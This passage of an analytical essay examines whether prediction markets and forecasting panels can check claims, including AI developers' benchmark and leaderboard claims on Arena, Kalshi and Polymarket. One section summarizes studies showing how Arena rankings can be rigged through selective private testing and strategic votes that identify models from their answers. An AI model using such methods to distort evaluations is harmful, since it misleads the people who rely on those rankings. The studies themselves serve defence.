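|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 40 | 15 | 28 (70%) | 23 (58%) |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 11 | 11 (61%) | 11 (61%) |
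| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 11 | 18 (75%) | 16 (67%) |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 13 | 18 (86%) | 18 (86%) |
| All four | 103 | 50 | 75 (73%) | 68 (66%) |

In economics, both methods did only as well as assuming that every finding would replicate. Sorting the same forecasts by type of result also shows a difference between doubt and trust that the overall hit rates obscure. Here a price or average answer below 50% counts as doubt, and a failed replication counts as an overstated claim.

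| Result | Market | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Early detection: doubted, and failed to replicate | 28 | 20 |
| Wrong acceptance: trusted, but failed to replicate | 25 | 33 |
| False alarm: doubted, but replicated | 3 | 2 |
| Correct acceptance: trusted, and replicated | 47 | 48 |

When the market price was below 50%, the finding failed to replicate 90% of the time. But only 28 of the 53 findings that failed were priced below 50%, and about a third of the findings priced above 50% also failed. The average price implied that 63% of the findings would replicate, but only about half did. A low price was therefore a better reason to doubt a finding than a high price was to trust one.

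The market's advantage over the survey was small, and the difference between 73% and 66% is not statistically significant. Market prices did have a smaller average error, 0.384 compared with 0.423, partly because they were more extreme than survey averages, which tend to cluster near the middle. Error here is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for a successful replication and 0 for a failure. When Gordon and colleagues replaced the survey average with the share of people who thought a finding more likely than not to replicate, the survey's error fell to 0.39. Someone who can survey the same experts therefore gets most of the benefit without running a market.

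Some apparent forecasting errors may have been errors in the replications. The first two projects used enough participants to have about a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the published one, but they could easily miss a real effect that was smaller. To reduce this risk, the *Nature* and *Science* project (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2018, *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*) collected more data whenever a first attempt failed, until it had a 90% chance of detecting an effect half the published size. Forecasters did best in this project, where the average market price of 63% almost matched the replication rate of 62%. This could be luck, since the project covered only 21 findings, but it fits the idea that better tests make forecasters look more accurate.

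Camerer and colleagues also estimated that even the true effects were on average only 71% as large as the original papers had reported. A yes-or-no contract on replication pays in full on a true finding whose size was exaggerated, so it would not reveal the exaggeration. A contract on whether a new AI model beats its rivals would have the same problem if the developer had exaggerated only the size of the model's lead.

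A simple statistical rule did about as well as the traders. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, so a smaller p-value usually indicates stronger evidence. In the pooled data, 74% of findings with p-values of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. These rates imply that someone who expected only the findings with the smaller p-values to replicate would have been correct about 73% of the time, the same as the market.

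*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2024) tested this more directly by setting the opening price of each contract from the p-value. The opening prices classified 76% of the claims correctly, the final prices 69%, and the survey averages 72%. The margins of error overlap on a finer measure of accuracy, so the drop after trading may be due to chance, but there is no sign that trading improved the forecasts.

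Other projects also found little difference between markets and surveys. In *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (2020), market and survey forecasts had a correlation of 0.935, which measures their agreement rather than their accuracy. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* (2023) reports accuracy between 61% and 86% for large forecasting projects, including some that used structured group discussion instead of trading.

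The markets were also quick and cheap. Gordon and colleagues found that 65% of the eventual reduction in error came within the first hour of trading and 90% within a week. Dreber and colleagues gave traders roughly $10,000 in total for markets on 44 findings.

### Bets inside companies

Some companies have let their own employees bet on whether official goals will be met. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) examines such markets at Google, Ford and a basic materials conglomerate that the published version calls Firm X. Google's markets covered more than 60% of its company-wide quarterly goals, such as launching a product on time or reaching a target number of users. Traders used an artificial currency that gave them chances to win prizes.

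At least once, the bets showed that an official goal was unrealistic. Google had tried for six quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, and employees had bet heavily that it would keep failing. At a company-wide meeting, an executive called the betting "extremely harsh" and joked about being outraged by "the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Managers changed the plans for the team and the type of candidate they wanted, and made the hire that quarter.

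On average, Google's employees were too optimistic about their employer. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found that outcomes good for Google were overpriced by about ten percentage points. In markets with two possible outcomes, the better one for Google traded at an average of 46% but happened only about 20% of the time. Cowgill and Zitzewitz later traced the bias mainly to bets on whether projects would finish on schedule. Members of the project team and their friends made about a tenth of the trades and tended to take the optimistic side. Newly hired employees were also optimistic. When Google's share price rose 2%, prices for good outcomes tended to be three to four points higher.

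Team members may have wanted to impress their managers or may have overestimated themselves. Other employees corrected part of the error. Longer-serving software engineers at Google's headquarters were less optimistic and made more profitable trades, and the bias had essentially disappeared by the end of the period studied. People close to a project can be worse than others at judging whether it will succeed, even when they know more about it.

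At Ford, employees forecast weekly sales of six vehicle models. Their average squared error was 25% lower than that of the company's expert forecasters, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.104). Ford's markets on whether focus groups would like proposed features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, performed poorly. Traders overpriced features that had mixed support among employees, and those features never reached the required level of interest.

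Firm X invited 58 employees with relevant expertise to bet on outside events such as commodity prices and economic statistics, and 57 took part. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found almost no bias in the market's prices. The employees had little personal stake in most of the outcomes, which may have kept them objective. They were also much more experienced, averaging 220 trades each, compared with 48 at Google and 10 at Ford, so it is unclear from this comparison whether experience or the lack of a personal stake mattered more.

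### What the successes had in common

*An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science* (2009) argues that prediction markets work best when someone can judge the outcome objectively at a specific time, and the best results came when traders knew those terms in advance. Scientists rarely settle a broad hypothesis this way, because agreement builds up gradually over many studies. A bet on the result of one planned experiment avoids this problem. Dreber and colleagues fixed the statistical threshold for success in advance, and the replication teams planned to finish within about two months.

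Betting against a claim is also less risky when the claim will be checked soon. In 1999 there was no set date for checking whether a ".com" name was worth anything, so a short seller who doubted it could be right and still run out of money while the price kept rising. A trader who doubts a psychology finding risks only the price of the contract and gets an answer within weeks.

Betting contracts on company earnings, launched in September 2025, apply the same design to corporate performance. According to *Financial Prediction Markets*, each contract pays $1 if a company's reported earnings per share exceed the analysts' average forecast, which the contract fixes about six to ten days before the announcement. The outcome is precise and known soon, but the company reports the deciding figure, so a sceptic who was right about its performance could still lose the bet if the company inflated its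 earnings.

In the replication markets, someone other than the claimant ran the deciding test. Such tests are expensive, and Dreber and colleagues suggested two ways to reduce the cost. Organizers could open markets on many findings and then replicate a random selection, or they could use the prices to choose which findings to test. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024) used the second method.

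The traders in the more successful markets also knew the subject well. The psychologists could read the original paper and the plan for the replication, and the employees at Google and Firm X worked in the businesses they were forecasting. But expertise somewhere in a company is not enough. The engineers' knowledge about the seals on Challenger's boosters had no visible effect on the price until after the explosion.

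A market can meet all of these conditions and still forecast poorly. Ford's feature markets had a defined outcome, a near date, knowledgeable traders and focus groups to settle the bets, but the prices were badly wrong. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* (2021) describes a similar disappointment in a social science programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Researchers bet on the results of new experiments, but there was little evidence that they could predict them.

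A likely reason is that the DARPA traders had less information, because nobody had yet run the experiments they were betting on. People who bet on a replication can examine a completed study, including its sample size and p-value, and the p-value alone predicted replication about as well as the market did. If this explanation is right, traders should be better at judging an AI developer's claim when the developer publishes its test settings and detailed results, rather than only a headline score.

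## Betting contracts on model releases and rankings

Most contracts on AI models trade on Polymarket and Kalshi. Traders mainly bet on when a company will release a model and which company will lead a public ranking at the end of the month. A much smaller group of contracts pays if a model's score passes a threshold. Contracts on AI models rarely work like those in the replication markets, each of which paid according to whether one published finding replicated.

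The contracts about GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, give an idea of the sums traded. The figures below come from Struct and Accrue, two websites that track trading on Polymarket. Volume counts every trade, so a contract that is resold is counted again each time.

| Contract | What decides it | Volume | Traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 public by 10 August 2025 | OpenAI's announcements and press reports | $3 million | 1,481 |
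| GPT-5 public by 15 August 2025 | OpenAI's announcements and press reports | $1 million | 1,104 |
| GPT-5 public on exactly 5 August 2025 | OpenAI's announcements and press reports | $24,000 | 108 |
| Google has the top model on 31 August 2025 | Arena leaderboard | $2 million | 3,554 |
| Anthropic has the best model at the end of June 2026 | Arena leaderboard | $1.79 million | not listed |
| Any model reaches a set Arena score by 31 December 2026 (five thresholds) | Arena leaderboard | $95,000 | not listed |

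None of these contracts paid out based on whether a developer's published benchmark score was accurate. They are also small by the exchanges' standards. Traders wagered more than $47.3 million on a single Kalshi market about who would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl, according to Fortune (2026).

A date contract tests a company's schedule, and the company controls the outcome. Polymarket's contracts on GPT-5 paid if OpenAI made the model available to the general public by the deadline. An open waiting list counted, a closed trial did not, and OpenAI's own statements were the main resolution source. A few days before the launch, the implied probability of a release by 10 August was 75%, according to Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week*. Altman had dropped hints on a podcast and on X, and the press had printed leaks. (Some observers also suspected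 that insiders were buying through new accounts.)

Traders also predicted the release date of GPT-5.5 well. *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026) reports that the implied probability of a release by 23 April 2026 rose from 64% to 93% in a week, after a leak from OpenAI's programming tool Codex. OpenAI released the model that day, and trading over 24 hours came to $342,392, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5* (Miller, 2026). The contracts would have paid the same if GPT-5.5 had been a poor model, so the case gets no score as a check on OpenAI's claims about the model.

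Contracts on scores come closer than ranking contracts to testing a developer's figures, because a ranking contract pays the same whether the leader wins by one point or by fifty, while prices at several score thresholds show how large an improvement traders expect. But hardly anyone trades them. The five thresholds in Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* had $38 of trading in one day. A similar contract, on a score of 1520, was priced at 64 cents with less than $1,000 of liquidity. Orrery's *Resolution Risk*, a guide to how contracts settle, describes that as too little for a reliable price.

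### The leaderboard that settles most ranking bets

Most ranking contracts depend on Arena, a website formerly known as Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Only then does the site show which models wrote them. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from pairwise results:

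chance that A's answer beats B's = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them, and a model with a 10-point lead should win 51.4%.

Voters tend to favour longer answers with headings and lists. Arena can estimate and remove the effect of length and formatting on the votes, an adjustment it calls style control. By August 2025 the leaderboard showed adjusted ratings by default, but Polymarket's main contract used the unadjusted ones. A month later, traders could also bet on a version that used the adjusted ratings, Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?*

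Arena's ratings have margins of error, so Arena has also published a rank that accounts for them. A model's "Rank (UB)" is one plus the number of models that are statistically better than it. Several models can therefore share first place, in which case a betting contract's tie-break rule determines which bettors get paid.

Contracts treat ties differently. Under Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, a tie in August 2025 would have gone to the company whose name came first alphabetically, which favoured Google over OpenAI. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* contract ranks models by rating, then by number of votes, then by earlier release. Kalshi's *TOPAI* required a company to be alone in first place on at least one day before the deadline. In Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025*, every "yes" contract would have lost if the top models tied.

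Some contracts separate two versions of the same model. In April 2026, Accrue listed a contract under which a tie between Anthropic's claude-opus-4-6 and claude-opus-4-6-thinking would go to the first, because its name is shorter. The terms in Orrery's *Will SpaceXAI have the best AI model at the end of August* show that Polymarket had switched from Arena's score to its rank column by August 2026. Prices from different months therefore don't always refer to the same event, even when the contracts have nearly identical titles.

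### GPT-5 and the "best model" contract

OpenAI called GPT-5 "much smarter across the board", and Altman told journalists that using it felt like "talking to a PhD level expert in any topic", according to Goldman (2025) in *Will GPT-5 let OpenAI break away from the pack?*. OpenAI also claimed the best results yet in mathematics, coding and health. It reported 94.6% on the mathematics competition AIME 2025 and 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, according to *OpenAI’s long-awaited GPT-5 has arrived* (2025).

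Before the launch, traders gave OpenAI about an 80% chance of having the top model on Arena at the end of August. During the live coding demonstration, Google's price rose from roughly 25 cents to roughly 80, according to the notes to a technology podcast, *Moonshots EP 186* (2025). Google released no new chatbot that day, but its odds moved from 3 to 1 against to 4 to 1 in favour, a factor of 12.

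The simplest explanation is that the contract used Arena's ratings without style control, which put Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1471 and GPT-5 at 1462. Arena had already tested GPT-5 under the codename "summit", and on launch day it announced that the model was first in text, web development and vision, but that ranking used style control. Some commentators thought instead that GPT-5 had disappointed people who watched the demonstration, and others thought that traders expected Google to release Gemini 3 before the end of the month.

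A nine-point gap means voters would prefer Gemini's answer 51.3% of the time. The difference in quality was almost too small to notice, but a ranking contract pays all or nothing. If Polymarket had used the default view of the same leaderboard, OpenAI would have been ahead on launch day.

Google stayed ahead. The contract on Google paid in full on 31 August, and the one on OpenAI paid nothing, as Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* shows. Some of the traders it lists had paid between 16 and 52 cents for OpenAI contracts that ended up worthless. Interest was wide. Accrue records about $5.7 million of trading on the other six companies it lists, including $1.7 million on xAI, which never came close. (Its figure for Google is $1.3 million, while Struct has $2 million. The two sites may count trades differently.)

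Independent evaluations of GPT-5 were more favorable than the market price. The model came first on Artificial Analysis's index at its highest reasoning setting, though the business professor Ethan Mollick pointed out in a comment quoted by Willison (2025) that it ranked below the older GPT-4.1 at its lowest. The evaluation group METR found that GPT-5 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about two hours, in line with the trend of earlier models.

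The coding claim was weaker. OpenAI had run 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Counting the other 23 as failures would cut GPT-5's score from 74.9% to about 71.5%, though the model would probably have solved some of them. When the research group Epoch AI ran the test with its own software, GPT-5 at a medium setting solved 59% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 solved 63%. In *GPT-5 hot take*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of OpenAI, noted that xAI's Grok 4 did better on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 and that OpenAI had left that comparison out of its livestream.

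GPT-5 was a leading model, and probably the best overall at its highest setting, but it did not lead everywhere. The fall in OpenAI's price was a false alarm for anyone who read it as evidence against the company's main claims. Someone who doubted only the coding claim might call the fall an early detection, but the contract did not depend on coding tests, and Epoch's result did not affect who got paid.

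Traders probably were not judging the model itself. Visitors to Arena could have come across "summit" and tried it before the launch, yet the price favoured OpenAI. Once the unadjusted ratings were public, a trader could make money by reading one number on a web page. If the price moved before those ratings appeared, some traders may have learned something from the demonstration. Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain, so a researcher could compare their times with the time of Arena's update.

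Reading a contract's rules closely can be profitable. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent bet real money on Kalshi for a month. One contract paid if the US oil reserve was above 415 million barrels on 1 April. The government had announced a large release of oil, and most traders expected the level to fall. The agent's forecast of the release was no better than anyone else's, but it noticed that the official count was taken at 7 a.m. on Fridays, before the first shipments could affect it. It bought 81 "yes" contracts at 12 cents and sold them the next day at 87.

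Ranking contracts reward the same skill, especially when little time is left. Claude was priced at 98 cents in Robinhood's *Best AI this week* contract, which settled on 6 July 2026. A price that high mostly reflects who is already in first place and how little can change in a few days.

### When the next release changes the ranking

Over longer periods, traders also have to guess what every developer will release. *Best AI Model Odds* (Humphries, 2026) reports that on 27 September 2026, Polymarket traders gave Google an 8% chance of having the best model at the end of October and Anthropic a 75% chance of having it at the end of the year. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reports that by 13 October, traders in the October contract gave Google a 70% chance and Anthropic a 23% chance.

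Google's odds rose about 27-fold in 16 days. Traders were badly wrong on at least one of the two dates, because the September price was far too low if Google finished first and the October price was too high if it did not. Neither price can be used to check a claim by Google, because both also depended on what Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies would release before the end of the month.

Meta released its Muse Wonder models during the same contest, and its implied probability of taking first place rose from about 1.5% to 3.5%. Traders still did not expect Meta to win, but Muse Wonder could be as good as Meta claimed and still be worse than Google's best model. This case also gets no score, because someone who believed Meta's claims and someone who doubted them could agree on a price of 3.5 cents.

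### How developers and voters can distort the ranking

A contract that settles on Arena inherits its weaknesses. The best-known example is from April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for one of them, Maverick. That rating put it second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. But as Meta mentioned in the small print, the version on Arena was an "experimental" one that it had tuned for conversation and did not release.

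Arena responded that Meta's reading of its policy did not match what Arena expected from developers. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons to show what voters had liked, and promised to tighten its rules. The version that the public could download ranked about 30 places lower when Arena added it. Meta's claim was therefore overstated, at least for anyone who thought it described the released model.

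First-place contracts at the time offered traders little reward for recognizing that Meta's rating was misleading. Meta had claimed second place, so they could only bet that Meta would not be first, which most people already believed. The problem would have been more serious if the experimental version had ranked first when a contract settled. Kalshi's terms for its Arena contracts exclude revisions made after the contract expires, so traders who bet on Meta would have kept their winnings even if Arena had corrected the ranking the next day.

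Shortly afterwards, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the problem went beyond one model. Arena let some developers test several unreleased versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of all Arena's data, which helps a developer train models that Arena's voters like. Arena disputed parts of the analysis and defended private testing as a service open to every developer.

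Private testing can inflate a rating even if nobody trains on the data. Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good versions, and each measured rating has a standard error of five points. The highest of the 27 ratings will on average be about ten points too high by luck, which is slightly more than the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. New votes gradually correct the error after the release, but a contract that settles soon after a launch could still pay people who bet on the wrong company.

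Voters can also cheat to raise a model's rank. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes. Voting only for a favoured model is slow, because the model appears in about 1% of comparisons. But every vote affects all the ratings, so a cheater can also help the model by voting strategically in comparisons between two of its rivals. In the simulations, a few hundred extra votes cast with this method raised a model's rank.

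Blind voting does not fully prevent vote manipulation, because models have recognizable habits. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) could tell which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time. In an offline simulation, an attacker could change the ranking with about a thousand votes. The researchers worked with Arena on defences, including limits on voting speed, detection of suspicious users, logins and bot tests. These make an attack harder but not impossible.

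These studies show that rigging a ranking is feasible, but not that anyone has done it to win a bet. Traders do have a motive, however. Under Kalshi's terms, the exchange can question a trader's position once it exceeds $25,000 on a single model, and first place can depend on a few rating points.

### A Kalshi contract that named no leaderboard

In April 2026, Kalshi offered a contract on the "top AI model this month". Under its one-sentence published rule, the contract would pay if claude-opus-4-6-thinking was "the top-ranked AI model" at 10 a.m. on 30 April. The rule did not specify whose ranking would count. Gu and colleagues, one of whom works at Kalshi, excluded the contract from their trading experiment for this reason and contacted the exchange about it.

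The omission matters because rankings disagree. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5 first, while Arena's unadjusted ratings put Gemini 2.5 Pro first. A trader who understood both models well could have lost money by guessing wrong about which ranking Kalshi would use. The price of such a contract reflects both the chance that the model is best and the chance that Kalshi will choose a ranking that puts it first.

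Kalshi's longer terms for *TOPMODEL* name Chatbot Arena and give the full tie-break rules. If those terms governed the April contract, the rule existed, but the summary on the trading page left out the most important part. Gu and colleagues note that later monthly versions specify Arena.

When a contract's rules are unclear, the exchange has to decide how to settle it. At Kalshi, an internal team checks outcomes against the sources named in the contract, and a review committee handles ambiguous cases, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). In the Super Bowl market, Fortune reported, Kalshi could not decide whether the rapper Cardi B had "performed" when she danced at the halftime show. It settled the contract at the last price before it paused trading, 26 cents for "yes" and 74 cents for "no". This may be fair to traders,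 but the contract can't be used to score the market's accuracy, because the recorded outcome is the market's own price.

### The LiveBench coding contract

Kalshi also has a contract with a much more precise rule. It pays according to which company's model ranks first on the "Coding Average" of the benchmark LiveBench at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. Later revisions do not count. LiveBench scores models on writing and completing code, and its organizers regularly rewrite the questions to keep models from memorizing the answers. Because LiveBench doesn't rely on crowd votes, it avoids the kind of vote-rigging that threatens Arena.

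*AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (商傳媒, 2026) describes the contest in late August. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was first with 85.99, and OpenAI had four of the top six models, led by GPT-5.6 Sol with 83.94. Traders were bidding close to 60 cents for Anthropic, but a panel of eight put OpenAI slightly ahead, with a median probability of 36.7% to Anthropic's 35.0%.

商傳媒 describes the panel as experts from different fields but names none of them. Its term for the group, "AI 評審團" (AI jury), could also mean a panel of eight AI models. Without names or a record of earlier forecasts, readers have little reason to trust the panel more than the traders, or less.

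The panel's reasoning is more useful than its credentials. Seven of the eight members thought the biggest unknown was whether OpenAI would release a version of GPT-5.6 under Codex, its brand for programming models. GPT-5.2 Codex, an older model, was still within half a point of GPT-5.6 Sol. The panel considered possible releases over the next four months, while bettors who set the price near 60 cents may have given more weight to Anthropic's existing two-point lead.

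The panel also gave a 9.5% chance that a company without a Kalshi contract would win. This was a real possibility, since one such company, Abacus.AI, was in fifth place with a model it had adapted from Kimi K3. If an unlisted company wins, all nine of Kalshi's contracts pay nothing, so their prices should add up to less than a dollar. A trader who forgets this will pay too much for every contract.

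Differences among the traders cannot easily explain the gap. Even under Manski's assumptions, the loosest of those discussed earlier, a price of 60 cents implies that the traders' average belief was at least 36%, and the panel's median was just below that.

The contract also depends on which version of a model LiveBench tests. Anthropic announced Fable 5 on 9 June and suspended it three days later because of American export controls. The company brought it back on 1 July with added safety filters that also blocked some harmless coding requests. Some experts believe the score of 85.99 already includes the effect of the filters. If so, it measures the product customers can buy, which may be weaker at coding than the model Anthropic first announced.

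The contract is still open and cannot be scored before 31 December. Even then, one result will be weak evidence of whether 60% or 35% was the better forecast, because an Anthropic win would be unsurprising at either probability.

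## Forecasting platforms and expert panels

Metaculus users can post forecasts without finding a trading partner. They enter a probability, or a range of values if the question asks for a number or a date, and can revise it at any time. The site publishes the median of users' forecasts, giving recent ones more weight. If five equally weighted users put the chance of an event at 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 95%, the published figure is 30%, and it would stay at 30% if the user at 95% went up to 99%.

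In a market, a trader who is sure that the price is wrong can keep buying until it moves or they run out of money. One well-informed person can therefore sometimes correct a whole market, but would barely move a median forecast, however good their information.

### Why honest forecasts score best

With no money at stake, a platform needs another way to encourage people to report what they really think. Most use a scoring rule. The simplest is the Brier score, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

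Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance. Reporting 30% gives a score of 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not, for an expected score of 0.21. Reporting 10% to look bold or 50% to look cautious raises the expected score to 0.25. For a belief p and a report q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only when the report matches the belief.

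Not every measure of error rewards honest forecasts. The replication projects compared markets and surveys by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, and on that measure someone who believes 30% minimizes their expected error by reporting 0%. Metaculus uses logarithmic scores, which reward honesty as the Brier score does but penalize confident mistakes more severely.

### When will general AI arrive?

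A scoring rule can only score forecasts once the answer is known, which is a problem for the best-known Metaculus question about AI. Forecasters predict when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. A single piece of software has to meet all the criteria. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money copy of the question, one criterion is a two-hour conversation by text, image and audio with judges trying to tell the system from a human. The system also needs general robotic abilities and high scores on several knowledge benchmarks.

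Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) shows that in February 2025, the median prediction of 1,499 forecasters was April 2030. By 30 October, the median was June 2033, according to the page of a related question by the Metaculus user Anthony (2020). The predicted date had moved later even though Gemini 2.5, Claude 4, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had come out in between. A copy saved by Longterm Wiki in March 2026 shows a slightly earlier median of September 2032.

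Andrews and Farboodi sorted 30 releases into good and bad news for their study of bond yields by comparing the median forecast date 15 days before each release with the median 15 days after. It moved earlier around 17 releases (good news) and later around 13 (bad news). A later date might equally mean that forecasters thought the developer was exaggerating, that an honest result had fallen short of their hopes, or that the median was drifting for other reasons. On a different question, whether human-level AI would exist before 2040, even the 13 "bad" releases looked like good news on average.

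The effect of one developer's benchmark score would be hard to detect in such a forecast. The middle half of the February 2025 distribution ran from October 2026 to April 2038, and a mathematics score doesn't measure progress on the robotics criterion. Definitions alone can move the forecast date by more than a decade. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute, a research non-profit, surveys regularly. In spring 2026 these experts gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming that it arrives this century, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Their definition leaves out robotics but requires a system to beat about nine in ten professionals in every desk job at a limited cost.

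### Too little progress or too much?

Anyone can check forecasts on questions that settle within a few years. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments) about threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI systems later achieved.

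| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible, and a forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not simply distrust new technology. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither their individual forecasts nor their medians beat a simple rule that extended the trend.

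Specialists in biological risk also underestimated AI progress. A July 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters. Most of the experts predicted that AI would not reach one critical capability until after 2030, but models had already reached it in early 2025.

A more enthusiastic group made more accurate forecasts. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict the best benchmark scores of 2025. Most of the 421 respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results.

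| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

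Forecasts were too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, but the revenue forecast was far too low. The survey's outdated starting figure explains only part of the revenue error. Respondents gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the revenue figure, but only 58% of those ranges did. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical and biological risk to "high", which it did. OpenAI decided the rating itself, so the question tested whether people could predict an official claim, not whether the claim was right.

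The Cybench error arose partly because some respondents expected developers to avoid reporting high hacking scores for fear of unwelcome scrutiny. A low forecast can therefore reflect a view about what companies will publish rather than doubt about what their models can do.

Some forecasters have overestimated how fast AI would improve. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

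In 2026, AI models almost reached a year-end forecast of their software ability within weeks. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, conceded in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that forecasts of software ability from mid-January looked much too conservative a few weeks later.

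Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* is still open and may end differently. In April 2026, traders gave a probability of more than 50% to a score between 170 and 180. The index combines many benchmarks, and the highest score in mid-September was 166, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. AI Digest's survey for 2026, which covers topics including benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, also can't be scored until the end of the year.

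On balance, expert panels have expected too little progress, which makes them likely to doubt true claims. Suppose a developer announces a result like the four in the 2022 tournament, and is five times as likely to do so if the result is real as if it is not. Someone who starts from the superforecasters' average of 9.7% should give the claim a 35% chance of being true, while someone who starts from the experts' 24.6% should give it 62%. All four results were real, so the first person would have wrongly doubted the claim despite reasoning correctly, because their starting estimate was too low.

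### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

Forecasters had a chance to catch an inflated score in the winter of 2024–25. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, when the best models solved about 2% of its problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2%. OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became public the same day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI also had access to the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it ran its own test. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI promised a set of 50 held-out problems for that purpose.

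Someone then opened a Manifold market on almost exactly the right question, *Will o3 perform as well on the FrontierMath holdout dataset*. It would pay "yes" if o3 scored between 20% and 30% on the held-out problems. In mid-March 2025, after 38 people had traded, the price was 59%.

The price of 59% probably reflected the luck involved in a small test more than doubt about OpenAI's figure. With only 50 problems, a model that truly solves 25% of such problems would score between 20% and 30% only about 67% of the time. A model that truly solves 10% would do so about 2% of the time. If those were the only two possibilities, the price would imply a chance of nearly 90% that OpenAI's figure was accurate. The implied chance would be higher if traders worried that OpenAI might refuse the test, because a refusal also counted as "no".

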